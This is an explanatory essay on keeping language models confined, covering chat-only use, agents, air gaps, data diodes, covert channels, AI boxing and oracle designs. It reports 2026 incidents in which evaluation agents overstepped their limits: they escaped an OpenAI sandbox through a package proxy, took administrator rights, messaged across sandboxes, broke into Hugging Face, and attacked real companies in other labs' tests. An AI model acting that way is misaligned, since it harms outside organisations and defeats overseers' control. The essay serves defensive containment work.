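# Keeping a language model in a chat window: what air gaps and hand copying prevent, and where they leak

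## What it means to confine a language model to text

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. In chat-only use, it can only return text in a conversation. Suppose a user has a folder of four hundred photographs and wants each file's name to show the date of the picture. She types the request into a chat window, and the model returns a short script. She reads the script, copies it, pastes it into a terminal (the window in which a computer accepts typed commands) and presses Enter to run it, which renames the files.

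That path has five parts. The prompt is everything the model receives: the typed request, earlier messages, attached files and usually some standing instructions from the provider. The model turns the prompt into a string of characters, which the chat window displays. Nothing on the user's disk has changed yet. The clipboard, the operating system's temporary store for copied data, holds the script until she pastes it. Execution begins when she presses Enter, and the script runs with all her permissions on that machine.

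The user does two jobs, hand copying and human inspection. Hand copying means moving the model's output to the editor, terminal or document where it takes effect. Human inspection means reading an output and deciding whether to use it before it takes effect. She could easily copy the twelve lines without reading them, though people tend to treat the two jobs as one. Hand copying is a form of containment, which means limiting what a system can reach, whatever it tries to do. Inspection depends on how well the user understands what she reads. She has to catch, among other things, side effects, which are anything the code changes or sends beyond the result she ran it for, such as a second folder that the script also renames.

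### Five arrangements

How much a language model can reach depends on the software around it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a tool call, which is a structured request for an operation such as running a command or fetching a page. Separate software carries out the operation and puts the result back into the conversation. The same model can therefore be limited to a chat window or set up to issue commands all night. Current practice falls roughly into five arrangements, listed here from least access to most.

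In the most restricted setup, the model runs on an air-gapped machine. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as a separation in which two systems have no physical connection and data crosses between them only when a person moves it. Its example is a disk that someone carries across a room. For a modern laptop, the definition also has to exclude wireless links. The user copies the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) onto the machine beforehand and carries the output away by hand, so a person causes every effect beyond that machine.

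An online chat without tools gives the model no more power to act, even though the model now runs on the provider's servers, which are connected to the internet. It stays confined because the provider has attached no software that treats its replies as commands. The replies only appear on a screen, and a person still causes every effect, as in the case of the photographs.

Many people who think they are using this kind of chat are probably using the next kind, a chat with tools that run on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can search the web when it needs current information. Anthropic also runs web searches, page fetches and short programs on its own machines, and one request can set off several of them before the model replies. They have usually finished by the time the user sees a record of them. Here the provider's software causes the effect, in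 response to the model's tool call, and the user decides only to send the message and leave the tool switched on. The effect of a web search is small, since some site just receives a request. It can be much larger with a connector, which lets the model read from or act in an outside account such as a mailbox.

The fourth arrangement is an agent that asks before each action. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It emits a tool call, software runs the call and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or something stops it. With coding agents, that software often runs on the user's own computer. The owner of the photographs would see a request to run a renaming command and click to approve it. The agent's software would then run the command without her copying anything.

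In practice, such agents do not ask about every action. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent Codex runs a set of trusted commands without asking, even under a policy called "untrusted". People can also become less careful when they review the requests they do get. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts in the company's own coding agent. Most of those prompts were likely for safe, routine commands, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic nonetheless takes it as a sign that many users click by reflex, as one would expect from review fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with approving many similar items, nearly all of them harmless.

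The last case is an agent that acts without asking a person for approval. Software carries out the model's tool calls, and the person decides earlier, when choosing the settings and wording the task. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In August 2026 the company changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so that an automated check now reviews each action in the user's place. The agent goes back to asking a person if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

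The order is only approximate, because what an agent can access and when it must ask permission are separate settings. OpenAI describes Codex's controls as two layers. The sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks running code can reach, and the approval policy sets when the agent must stop for a person. An agent that never asks, but runs in a sandbox with no network and one disposable folder, can do less harm than an agent that asks every time but can access the whole machine and has a tired user approving its requests.

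### Two purposes of isolation

People isolate computers for two reasons that discussions of AI often mix up: to keep outsiders away from data inside the boundary, and to keep the model from acting outside it. A law firm that runs a model offline on its clients' files has the first purpose, and might let the model run any command on that machine. A laboratory that tests a model it does not trust has the second, though it might use the same kind of computer, also with the network card removed.

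The difference shows up once the five arrangements stand side by side:

| Arrangement | Where the user's data goes | What turns output into an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped model, output carried by hand | Nowhere, until a person carries it out | A person |
| Online chat without tools | The provider's servers | A person |
| Chat with tools on the provider's servers | The provider's servers, plus any site or account the tools contact | The provider's software; a person for anything copied by hand |
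| Agent that asks before each action | The provider, if the model runs there, plus wherever approved commands send it | Software, after a person's approval |
| Agent that does not ask | The provider, if the model runs there, plus wherever any permitted command sends it | Software |

The setups in the first two rows limit what the model can do equally, but they differ greatly in who might read the user's files. A user who moves from an online chat to an offline machine gains a good deal of privacy. The move adds much less protection against a bad script, because she was already the only one who could run it.

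Even for the second purpose, an air gap offers only partial protection. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) argue that disconnecting a dangerous system from the internet does nothing to protect the tests, the monitoring software or the hardware from tampering by that system. On a smaller scale, an ordinary agent on an offline laptop can still erase the disk.

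Both purposes apply to prompt injection, in which a model reads text containing planted instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a stranger without access to a mailbox can still send it a message containing such instructions. If a model can read that mailbox through a connector and also send mail, the instructions may get it to forward the mailbox's contents to the stranger. In a chat without tools, the same text can directly change only the model's reply.

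### From the confinement problem to AI boxing

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. The service may do the job badly, which leaves wrong output as evidence, or it may pass the data to its owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

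Lampson's list includes both obvious and obscure ways for a service to leak data. A service with memory can keep the data until the service's owner calls it. It can write to a file that the owner will read later, or send a message. It can encode information in the bill it issues. It can open and close files in a pattern that another program detects, because the system will not let one program write a file while another is reading it. It can also vary its load on the machine, which a program running at the same time can detect as changes in performance. Leaving memory aside, Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not intended to carry information.

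A confined program would certainly not leak if it made no calls on any other program, but Lampson judged this total isolation "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak. He set out weaker, workable rules. Any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. The confined program's caller, rather than the program itself, must determine what goes into each legitimate or covert channel. The operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson warned that enforcement might be resource-intensive and suggested a less demanding alternative, which was to tolerate some leakage and cap its rate. In a 1975 reply quoted in Portland State University lecture slides (2007), Lipner found that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, while closing the covert channel carried an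 "unreasonable performance penalty".

A chat window is a legitimate channel in this scheme, and Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* gives a text terminal as its example of one. But a chat window carries an unusually large amount of information for such a channel. Lampson thought a bill in a restricted form could carry as little as a few bits or tens of bits, while a page of code carries thousands. Lampson's rule would also require the user to fix the contents in advance, but she would not need the model if she already knew what the script should be, so her remaining option is to read what the model writes.

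Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. For example, the chat window confined the model while it wrote the photograph script, but nothing confines the script once it is in the terminal. A user who followed the spirit of Lampson's rule about called programs would run the script in a sandbox first.

Writers on advanced AI worried about confining a program with dangerous aims of its own, whereas Lampson worried about one that served a dishonest owner. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reported the engineer Eric Drexler's view that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely, which is close to what a careful chat user does now. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" and compared it to being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly.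 A minute for the captors would be nearly two years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. The argument depends heavily on the gap in speed and ability, so it does not apply directly to a model that writes a renaming script, but it does bear on what happens as models improve and their readers stay the same.

This idea became known as "AI boxing". The Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, describes it as isolating a powerful AI except for limited communication with a human. The two difficulties it lists are blocking every other route to the world and keeping the AI from persuading that human to let it out. People have acted out the second difficulty as a game. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a 2021 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, defines boxing as physical or informational containment that limits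 a system's sensors and actuators. By that definition, web search is a sensor for a chat model, and a connector that sends mail is an actuator.

A related idea is the oracle, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties even in that narrow design. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) restated the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of "leakproofing" as an AI confinement problem and offered a protocol that might delay harm.

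Later work has mostly kept to that modest aim. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) starts from the need to test human-level systems before anyone uses them. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues treat "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms. They agree with the sceptics that containment is not a long-term solution, but want to use it to study a system while developers work on making it safe by other means.

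Someone who keeps a model in a chat window today has a more modest version of the same problem, and she needs to work out what the arrangement prevents, what its drawbacks are, and where it fails. What it prevents depends on which of the two purposes she has. The main drawback is inconvenience, which can lead people to bypass the confinement. Babcock and colleagues feared that containment could be so awkward that a researcher would break something critical to security to get around a limitation, and a chat user who tires of copying can do much the same by switching to an agent. She also may not be able to find every leak. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and including a person makes the system more complex than that.

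## How network isolation works and how it has failed

An air gap avoids the need to list every channel out of a running system, a task Lampson thought nobody could finish. If a machine has no links, nobody has to judge which traffic is harmless. In practice, a modern computer has more links than its owner set up, and its users nearly always need to move something in or out.

### What an air gap has to cut

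Network cables are easy to find and unplug, but radios take more care. Most laptops have Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and some also have a cellular modem. A program with enough rights can switch a radio back on after the owner has turned it off in the settings, so removing the radio's card is more reliable.

Shared services can undermine a machine's isolation in ways that are harder to notice. A machine with no direct route to the internet may still check passwords, store backups or fetch software through a local server. If that server is online, the machine is indirectly connected, and its isolation depends on how secure the server's software is. Updates raise a similar problem because the operating system, the virus scanner and the program that runs the model may all check for new versions automatically. An owner who blocks these checks has to carry updates in by hand or live with known security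 flaws.

A firewall leaves the network link in place and relies on software to block traffic, so it does not create an air gap. That software can let unwanted traffic through if someone edits the rules carelessly or an attacker finds a flaw.

Isolation also makes the work harder. *An Isolated Network for Research* (Bishop and Heberlein, 1996) described a network for analysing vulnerabilities and attack tools, and noted that isolating it conflicted with the need to bring in data from the internet. Organisations that face this daily often use a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A common design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so the receiving side cannot send anything back, even if its software is faulty. Most internet protocols require the receiver to acknowledge the data it gets, so a computer on each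 side has to supply the missing half of the exchange.

The protection a data diode gives depends on its direction. A diode that points inward lets a secret network receive documents and updates while nothing leaves by that link, but it doesn't filter out malicious files. A power plant might use a diode that points outward to publish readings from its control system while blocking outside commands. An outward diode would be a poor way to confine a model, because software inside could still send anything out, even if it never received a reply.

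### Carried media and covert signals

Most isolated machines exchange data with the outside on portable drives, and attackers have mostly used the same route. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that security researchers discovered in June 2010. It targeted the equipment controlling uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where the control computers normally had no internet connection. It spread on USB drives and in the project files that engineers share when they program industrial controllers. The security company Symantec traced the infections to five organisations in Iran. The attackers probably expected an employee or contractor to carry the worm from there to the target. Because they could not rely on sending it instructions once it was inside, they built in what it needed beforehand.

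Anyone who sets up a model offline also deliberately brings in a very large file from the internet, the model's weights. Some older weight formats can run code when loaded, so the weights file deserves the same suspicion as any other program.

Removable media can also carry data out. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network with no open connection to the internet and took them away on disc. The network's isolation did not prevent this, because Manning was authorised to use the network.

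Researchers have also shown that two computers can communicate with no link at all, by sound or by stray radio emissions. The published rates are low:

- Hanspach and Goetz (2013) sent about 20 bits per second between ordinary laptops up to 20 metres apart, using near-ultrasonic sound from the built-in speakers.
- A group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel varied the speed of a computer's cooling fan and reached about 900 bits per hour.
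- Mordechai Guri, of the same university, reached about 1,000 bits per second in 2024 from the radio emissions of a computer's memory.

A 256-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds to send by ultrasound and 17 minutes by fan. A 700-megabyte file would take about 65 days even at the highest of these rates. A person who carries a 64-gigabyte drive across a room in a minute moves more than eight billion bits a second. Ultrasound, fans and similar methods also need hostile software already running on the isolated machine and a receiver nearby. They are a small concern for most people, though a serious one for someone guarding keys from an intelligence service. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious tools built to cross air gaps. All of them used USB drives, and ESET found no case in which attackers had used sound or radio emissions.

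Covert signals matter even less for a chat-only model on an offline laptop, because the model can't control the fan or the speaker unless the user lets it run commands there.

### Models on government networks

Governments run language models on isolated networks mainly to protect what their staff type into them. An intelligence analyst's questions can be as revealing as the documents submitted with them, and an ordinary online chat would put both on a company's servers. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had deployed a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network that only the government could reach. The model could read files but did not learn from them, to keep one user's secrets out of another user's answers.

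This works well for the first purpose of isolation, keeping outsiders away from the data, but less well for the second. A government network may connect thousands of computers, and an agent with tools could act on any of them that its permissions allowed, without leaving the network. An analyst with the right access can still carry the output away, as Manning did. The model also cannot look anything up, so its knowledge becomes outdated unless someone brings in new material.

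### The package proxy at OpenAI

The AI developers whose isolation failed in 2026 had tested models in sandboxes on networked computers, not on air-gapped ones. They believed the sandboxes could not reach the open internet.

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards off so that the scores would show the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 explains that the agents needed ordinary software packages to do their work. To keep them from contacting public download sites directly, the company used Artifactory as a package proxy, a server inside its own network that fetches packages from the internet and passes on copies. Each sandbox could reach the proxy, which could reach the internet. The proxy was a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, but it broke his rule for such channels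 because the confined program decided what to request.

Agents first used the proxy to relay requests to outside sites on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed some disallowed internet access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked the proxy offline, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had obtained administrator rights on it. The company rebuilt the proxy, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

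They were looking for material about the test and reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of its production systems, ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it reported that an autonomous agent system had broken in and that it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about other activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff back to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. That was 12 days after the agents had regained internet access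 and nearly eight weeks after they first got out through the proxy. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of its agents' activities, that cast doubt on its ability to monitor them. OpenAI's later account points to a somewhat different weakness. Its tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the people who handled them did not conclude that the sandbox had failed. OpenAI concedes that its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the messages between agents, and that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

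The proxy also broke a second boundary, the one between agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Each agent had its own sandbox, but all of them could write to one shared server.

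OpenAI concluded that cutting direct internet access is not enough when a sandbox can reach shared services that offer "transitive paths" to the outside. It removed Artifactory from these workloads and now puts two independent layers of network controls around high-risk code. Such workloads may still use a cached internet service when a specific task needs it, and this permitted path is some cause for concern. On 26 May, other agents had used OpenAI's web cache, another approved service, to write to Hugging Face with login tokens that users had left exposed.

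### Machines that nobody had disconnected

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in their prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security-testing company that ran the environment.

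In four of the six runs, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In the other two, one model published a malicious package on a public software registry, and another scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these runs dates from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

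Anthropic explains in a later assessment that its first search was incomplete because the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a batch. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model had accidentally disabled its practice target and tried to end the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from doing so. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

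The figure of six runs in 141,006 counts only break-ins, so it may understate how often isolation failed. It would leave out a run in which the machine was online but the model found its flag inside the exercise.

Other developers had also used the same contractor. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from a misconfigured test. In an account separate from its report on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) describes how one model exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. ComplexDiscovery, a news site, reports that Irregular also operated the environment in an incident Meta disclosed.

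Agents broke out of OpenAI's own sandbox, whereas the machines in Irregular's tests were simply online, so the two failures need different remedies. Trying to open a public web page from Irregular's machines would have revealed the problem in a minute. The same check might well have revealed no problem at OpenAI, where three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed on 6 July, about 35 hours before an agent succeeded. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which seems right. That does not show that good isolation is enough in general, and researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face attack as agents become more capable.

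Telling the models that they were offline probably made things worse. Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models mistaking real systems for part of the exercise. It later concluded that it had trusted too much in what the models wrote about their beliefs, and that their reasoning leaned towards the idea that they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to give the model an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment that could be false. It also acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

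### Whether cyber tests should be online

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI deliberately connected its test machines to the internet so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox.

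AISI noticed within three days, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. The testers who thought they were offline took weeks or months to notice. Three cases are weak evidence, but people have less reason to watch a connection they believe does not exist.

By then, testers were debating whether to keep such exercises offline. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, who argues that measuring a model's abilities means getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Lahav and others suggest giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks the question is moot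 because models are being tested on the internet, intentionally or not.

*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought AISI obviously should never have given the models open internet access, particularly after the Hugging Face attack. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne warned in Insurance Journal that these models may have victims nobody knows about. Anthropic now asks evaluators to run cyber tests without internet access by default, and says it follows the same practices in its own tests.

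Realism is a reason to give agents some internet access during tests, but less than AISI gave. A criminal with the same model would be online, so a sealed test could underestimate what the model would let that person do. But if agents mainly need to download tools, a tester can supply the tools or permit a few named sites. Even a narrow path can fail, as OpenAI's proxy did, but reopening it in July took an unknown flaw, while the agents in AISI's tests needed no flaw. The people who bear the risk, such as the maintainer of that open-source project, also never agreed to take part. AISI has moved towards the critics' position. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test runs.

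### What to verify before saying "air-gapped"

A model that runs on its provider's servers cannot be air-gapped from the user's side, because prompts and replies have to travel. The most that a tester can seal is the sandbox where the model's commands run. Anthropic's rules for evaluators allow that sandbox one outside connection, to the interface through which software sends prompts to the model. "Air-gapped" properly describes only a model whose weights are on the isolated machine or network, and even then someone has to check several things:

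- The hardware. This means looking for radios and modems in the machine itself, not in its settings menu, and following every cable, including those to printers and shared storage.
- What the machine can reach, and what each of those things can reach in turn. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access and would have failed only the second half of this check.
- Tools that run somewhere else. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide to software for running AI evaluations, a sandbox's network rules do not govern web search or code execution on a model provider's servers. METR advises treating any such tool as network access.
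- Whether the boundary holds when something pushes on it. Anthropic asks evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- What happens when a control is missing. At its strict setting, METR's software refuses to start a run if it cannot apply one of its protections, which is safer than a warning that a busy person may not read.
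- Who carries media across the gap, in which direction, and who examines the files on the way.
- Whether all this is still true. OpenAI observes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so a check from the spring says little about a machine that has since gained a new printer, a backup service or a different administrator.

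## What copying by hand takes away from the model

An air gap limits where a machine can send data, while hand copying limits what a model's text can do. Hand copying restricts the model considerably, but less than it first seems to, because the text a person copies may be a program.

### Abilities lost and kept

Compared with an agent that makes its own tool calls, a chat-only model loses five things:

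- Acting without a human decision. An agent can delete a file at three in the morning. A chat model can only write the command that would delete it, and the file survives until someone runs that command. The decision may be careless, but a person always makes it.
- Speed. The model may write a command in a second. The user then has to find the right window, paste, press Enter and wait.
- Results. An agent receives the output of every command, but a chat model gets only what the user pastes back. If she pastes nothing, the model has no way to tell whether the script worked, failed or never left the clipboard.
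- Persistence between sessions. An agent with access to a disk can save notes, leave a program running or schedule one for next week. In a basic chat, each new conversation starts from an empty page. Many chat products now carry some notes from one conversation to the next, so this loss is often only partial.
- The user's credentials. An agent that works in her account can often use the passwords and login tokens stored there. In July's attack on Hugging Face, as Hugging Face described it, the agents collected cloud and cluster credentials from one machine and used them to move into several internal clusters. A chat model can't log in to anything. If the user pastes in a settings file that contains a password, she has exposed it to the provider, but the model still has nothing to log in with.

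The model keeps everything it learned in training, which may include detailed knowledge of security flaws. It also still controls the wording of its answers, including which facts they include or omit and how confident they sound.

The model also keeps whatever a pasted program can do once the user runs it, which restores much of what the list above takes away. The program runs at full speed with her permissions. It can use her saved logins, keep going overnight and schedule itself to start again. It can react to results, as long as the model wrote the possible reactions in advance. It can also restore the whole loop by sending its results to a model through a provider's API and running whatever comes back. The user has then installed an agent, perhaps without noticing. Only the decision to run the program reliably stays with her.

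### Seventeen thousand steps by hand

The Hugging Face attack, which the company reconstructed action by action, shows how much speed matters. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay based on the logs, contains 17,613 actions over four and a half days, or about 2.7 a minute. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds.

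If a person had carried each of those roughly 17,000 steps between a chat window and a terminal, at one minute a step, the copying would have taken about 283 hours, or 35 eight-hour working days. A minute is barely enough to paste a command, run it and paste the result back. If the person had also spent four minutes reading each command, the total would have exceeded 1,400 hours.

According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that most of the steps also failed, but that together they gradually opened a way in. The company attributed part of the danger to how quickly agents can replace a path that fails. With hand copying, each failure takes someone a minute, and it reaches the model only if she reports it. She would presumably have questioned what she was doing long before the ten-thousandth failed attempt to break into someone's servers.

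The figure of 283 hours overstates the protection, though, because it is based on copying every action separately. One paste of the photo script renames four hundred files, and could rename four hundred thousand. Hugging Face sorted the attackers' actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster had fitted into one script, a person pasting one script a minute would have needed about 105 hours, roughly as long as the attack took.

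A script can also handle failures. It can try a second method if the first doesn't work, and run through a thousand prepared attempts in a few minutes without further input from its user. But the model cannot respond to a result it did not foresee until someone pastes that result back. Hand copying therefore limits how many decisions the model can make using new information, but not how many effects each decision can have.

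Hand copying does more to make a task safer when the task needs many decisions from the model. It would greatly slow an intrusion into an unfamiliar network, where the model must keep making new ones because nobody knows beforehand what is on the next machine. It delays erasing a disk by only about a minute, because that takes one decision.

### How much an answer can carry

Besides counting decisions, one can measure in bits how much the model can specify with each. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. If the user accepts only answers from a fixed list of m possibilities, each answer carries at most log₂(m) bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from a list of 1,024 carries at most ten.

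Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to answer all twenty, so a person could in principle check each one beforehand to make sure that none leads to a bad outcome.

A program of 200 lines with 40 characters on each line has 8,000 characters. An ordinary keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space, so each character carries up to log₂(95), or about 6.6 bits. The program can therefore carry at most about 52,600 bits, some 2,600 times as much as the twenty answers. The real figure is lower, because most strings of that length are gibberish and working code is fairly predictable. Compression software commonly shrinks code to about a quarter of its stored size (8 bits per character), which would be about 16,000 bits for this program. That is still 800 times as much as the twenty answers, and nobody can list the possible programs in advance.

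This limit holds only if the list includes every reply the model can give. A model that can also decline to answer has three options per question, which raises the total for twenty questions from 20 bits to nearly 32. If the user can see how long each reply takes, the delay is also a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. Copying by hand at least keeps that timing from reaching the machine the user pastes into.

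The number of bits in a model's answer measures how many different answers it could have chosen from, and is a poor guide to how much harm the answer can do. A command that erases a user's files can be shorter than 12 characters, or under 80 bits. A wrong yes-or-no answer, which is a single bit, can kill someone who has asked whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Limiting the model to a short list of answers protects the user only if she has also thought about what she will do after each one.

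### Oracles with restricted answers or restricted rewards

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) based a design for a very dangerous system on the idea of a short list. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and selects whatever output earns the most reward, that escape earns the maximum, and that at least one possible message would get a human reader to release it. With an unrestricted text channel, such an oracle will produce that message.

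A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of permitted answers, and its designers leave the dangerous message off the list. They can do this by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. The estimate depends heavily on where the answers go. A message that persuades a wary scientist to do something reckless may need several paragraphs, while a dangerous terminal command can be only a dozen characters long.

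The design also needs the reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle gains nothing from what happens after the current question. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers, each harmless alone. Several oracles could split a message in the same way. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when someone reads the whole.

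A further difficulty is that people act on what they read. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that names the share likely to perform best over the coming week, with the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank that the named company achieves. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. But investors who see the answer may buy the share and push it up, so the oracle can earn a high reward by naming a company that its own answer will lift. The best questions for this design are ones where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

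Their second design, the counterfactual oracle, leaves the channel wide and removes the reward for manipulating the reader. The user asks for a quantity that will become known later, such as a company's profit. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs. An automatic system then hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true figure and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The rule is

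R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here o is the answer, F is the true value, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happened and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning its average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is a common example.

Suppose one answer in a hundred is erased. The expected reward is then 0.01 times the average score in the erased cases, because the other cases earn zero. A message that would persuade its reader to open the box can work only in the 99 unrewarded cases, and in the remaining case it scores badly as a forecast. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer.

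A small experiment in the same paper shows a drawback of that last condition. A simple neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if people did see it. A company due to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when the forecasts were hidden but not when they were public, because it was still predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast, and actual profits were 30% higher.

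The counterfactual design also needs a scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate, and questions whose answers that system can score. If someone asks whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is erased, or nothing rewards the oracle for answering well.

Both designs assume a system that picks every output to maximise a reward its designers have written down, which does not closely describe a chat model. A chat model usually receives no reward while it talks to a user. Its developers rewarded it during training, and they cannot be sure what tendencies those rewards left behind. When the rewards came from human raters, they were given for answers somebody had read, which is the opposite of what the counterfactual rule requires. Most of what people want from a chat window, such as a script or a letter, is also not a number that a machine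 can check three months later.

The low-bandwidth idea carries over better, because a sound list of allowed answers restricts the output regardless of what produced it. Someone who wants a model to sort her mail into five folders can have software accept only five labels and discard any other text, which leaves about 2.3 bits per message. The episodic condition is harder to meet, since in a normal conversation the model's later answers can build on its earlier ones. Opening a new chat for every question helps, but it does not fully solve the problem of the two oracles, because two copies of one model might arrive at the same plan without communicating.

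### BoMAI and the sealed room

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to prove that a boxed system with a wide text channel would have no use for power in the outside world. They called their design BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence.

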